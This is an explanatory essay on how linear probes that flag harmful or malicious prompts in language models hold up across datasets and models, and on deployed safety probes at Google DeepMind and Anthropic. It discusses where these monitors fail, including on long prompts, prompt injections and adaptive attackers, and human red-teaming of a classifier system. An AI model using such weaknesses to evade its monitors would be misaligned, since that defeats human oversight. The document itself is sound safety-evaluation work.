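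A threshold set on one dataset often fails on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) calibrated probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a dataset whose safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). A threshold that caught 90 per cent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench. Resetting the threshold on OR-Bench would bring the figure back to 90 per cent, but this requires labelled OR-Bench prompts.

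Standardising the target activations by their own mean and spread needs no labels, but it is still a form of adaptation because it requires collecting target data first. It can also reduce accuracy if the classes are unbalanced. In the worked example with two activations that both carry the label, if 90 per cent of the target examples are positive, subtracting the target mean pushes most positive examples towards the threshold, and accuracy falls from 92.1 to 65.0 per cent.

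### What a few labelled target examples can repair

A study can legitimately use labelled target examples if it reports how many it used and what it used them to set, and scores the probe on other target examples. That score is somewhere between a transfer score and a matched score.

Whether a few labels from the target can fix a probe depends on why it failed. In the earlier example where both activations rise by 3 in the target, the frozen probe is 50.1 per cent accurate because its threshold is in the wrong place. Ten labelled examples of each class are enough to put the threshold roughly halfway between the class averages, which raises expected accuracy to 91.6 per cent, close to the 92.1 per cent of a perfect threshold. The same number of labels helps very little if the probe has to learn a new direction. In the earlier calculation with 4,000 activations, a probe fitted to 20 correctly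 labelled examples would be only about 53 per cent accurate.

Reporting both AUROC and calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) helps show whether correcting a probe's probabilities would be enough. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning were correct. Probes calibrated on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, had an AUROC of 0.76 on the harder AIME problems, only 0.04 below probes calibrated on AIME. But their calibration error was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the probes calibrated on AIME. A correction curve fitted to a few labelled AIME answers could fix much of that error. When tested on MATH, probes calibrated on logic puzzles had an AUROC 0.10 lower and a calibration error 0.16 higher than probes calibrated on MATH,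 and a correction curve could improve only the calibration error.

The medical study fitted such curves to 100 labelled answers. A simple logistic curve lowered the average calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, while a more flexible curve lowered it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. Some of the remaining 0.135 may be noise. Even perfectly calibrated probabilities would typically show an error of around 0.1 with 100 test answers sorted into ten bins.

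### Leaving out whole datasets

To test whether a detector will work on unseen datasets, a researcher can calibrate it on all but one dataset, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, did this with 29 datasets containing 168,440 prompts, using probes on Llama-3.1-8B that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 when they split the prompts at random, but averaged 0.814 when they left out whole datasets. The best of five kinds of probe averaged 0.918 on the left-out datasets.

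The random split was easy because 22 of the 29 datasets contain only one class. A probe can therefore classify business emails or customer-support chats as harmless by recognising the type of text, without detecting anything about the user's intent.

The 0.998 AUROC comes from ranking prompts from all the datasets in one list, while the 0.918 and 0.814 are averages of AUROCs computed separately within the seven datasets that contain both classes. Malicious and harmless prompts may look more alike within a single dataset, so a cleaner baseline would be the AUROC of the probe trained on a random split, computed within each of those seven.

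Seven datasets are also a small sample. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0001 between random splits and 0.164 between left-out datasets. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its average of 0.814 across the left-out datasets runs from roughly 0.66 to 0.97, regardless of how many prompts each dataset contains.

David and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold fixed at 0.5. They reason that adjusting it for each left-out dataset would test the probe together with a calibrator fitted to that dataset, whereas they wanted to know how the probe performs without labels from it. Accuracy, weighted by dataset size, was between 77.5 and 82.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for calling every prompt harmless. All five kinds of probe flagged more than 97 per cent of the conversations in APIGen-MT, a harmless dataset about using software tools.

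A wrong threshold explains only part of the failure. In a separate test, David and colleagues used the labels of each left-out dataset to set a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of its harmless prompts. The linear probe then caught 38.9 per cent of the malicious prompts on average, compared with 97.4 per cent after a random split.

When a study leaves out one dataset, similar ones usually remain in the calibration data. Four of the 29 datasets contain direct prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions, so leaving out one of them tests the probe on new examples of a kind of attack it was calibrated on. To support a claim about new kinds of attack, a study needs to leave out all the datasets of one kind.

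### Calibration budgets, repeated splits and intervals

Probes can be compared fairly only if they have the same number of calibration examples and the same search over layers and settings. If the target has few labelled examples, the researcher can cut the source set to the same size and calibrate the pooled probe on a set of that size, drawn half from the source and half from the target. The medical study calibrated one probe on 400 textbook facts and another on 400 facts spread equally over the four registers. The mixed probe's AUROC was 0.061 higher on average on the three non-textbook registers, and at most 0.03 lower on textbook prose. Since both probes had the same number of examples, narrow calibration data must have caused part of the register drop.

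Repeating the split shows how much a result depends on which data the researcher happened to leave out. The medical study sorted questions into 15 specialties, then calibrated probes on seven and tested them on the other eight, using five random partitions. AUROC fell by an average of only 0.031. For one model, Gemma-3-4B, individual changes ranged from a loss of 0.094 to a gain of 0.058, so a single partition could have suggested either a real drop or an improvement.

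A study needs to group examples the same way when it computes confidence intervals as when it splits the data. The medical study therefore kept the correct and wrong versions of each fact together when resampling its test data.

Overlapping calibration sets are harder to allow for. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups and left out one at a time, so any two of the eight probes shared six of their seven calibration groups. Their results tend to be correlated, so an interval that treats them as eight independent values is too narrow, by an amount nobody can estimate from one dataset. Tsatsos also resampled the prompts of an independent test set, which avoids the overlap. But this keeps the probe fixed, so it misses the variation from calibrating on other prompts.

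### Moving a probe between models

A researcher can also keep the task and change the model, so that the old model's activations are the source and the new model's are the target. Tsatsos calibrated probes on four base models and applied each probe to two models trained from the same base, a reasoning model and a chat model. The tests kept the base model's layer and standardisation, and used labels from the new models only for scoring.

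On XSTest, the frozen probe's AUROC differed from its score on the base model by between −0.011 and +0.027. These differences don't measure how much the frozen probe loses compared with a fresh one. On the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe scored 0.926, which is 0.027 above its score on the base model but 0.025 below the 0.951 of a fresh probe trained on the chat version.

Tsatsos also measured the angle between the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in each successor and the same direction in the base model. The angles ranged from 17 to 35 degrees and showed no clear relationship with the change in AUROC. If rotation by an angle θ were the only cause of loss and both classes had the same spherical spread, the frozen probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them, or 82 to 86 per cent for the reasoning models. It kept 88 to 98 per cent, probably because part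 of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

Independently trained models don't share a coordinate system, and their activation vectors may even differ in their number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, address this with a fixed set of 300 or 600 anchor examples. They run the anchors through every model and describe each new example by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. This gives one number per anchor in every model, so a probe calibrated on one model's angles can be applied to another's. The anchored probes transferred well. An ordinary probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored at chance, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions.

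Bakker and Louizos call their main procedure "source-calibrated" transfer. It tests each candidate probe on the other source models and picks the one with the best average, so the choice uses no target labels. Depending on the type of task, the chosen probes kept an average of 85.0 to 99.1 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of anchored probes calibrated on the target model.

Such averages are weak evidence that a probe will transfer to a new model. In predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, a probe transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the original group, had an AUROC of 0.524. A probe calibrated on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 0.785, so the information was available but the transferred probe failed to detect it.

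Comparing two models by their matched scores has a different weakness, because the data may change along with the model. Zhang and colleagues found that correctness was much easier to predict from the activations of a reasoning model than from those of an ordinary chat model, and suggest that training on long reasoning may have strengthened the signal. But each model was probed on its own solutions, which differ in length and style and probably in how often they are correct. Giving both models the same solutions would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text, but it would also change the question, since at least one model would then be probed on solutions it did not write.

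### Tests of probes in deployed systems

Two AI companies published accounts in 2026 of probes built for their products. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used different kinds of data at each stage:

| Data | Fit the probe | Set the threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
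| Short harmless prompts and short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and conversations with several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long prompts, known jailbreaks and automated attacks | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears at more than one stage, and the bottom row gives transfer scores in the strict sense. Existing probes did particularly badly on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that score a prompt by its highest-scoring token or short passage, so that a long prompt cannot dilute a brief harmful request. If they noticed the problem on the same long prompts used to test the new designs, those results are somewhat optimistic. They report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

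*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. For earlier versions without probes, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds to flag 0.1 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. They tested the version with probes on live traffic, where it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. They also had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to break it, and nobody found a single method that extracted answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

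These tests measure the whole system, so they don't show how well the probe would do alone. Because the live traffic had no labels, the 0.05 per cent is only an upper limit on the share of exchanges that were false alarms. Only the deliberate attacks provide evidence about what the system misses.
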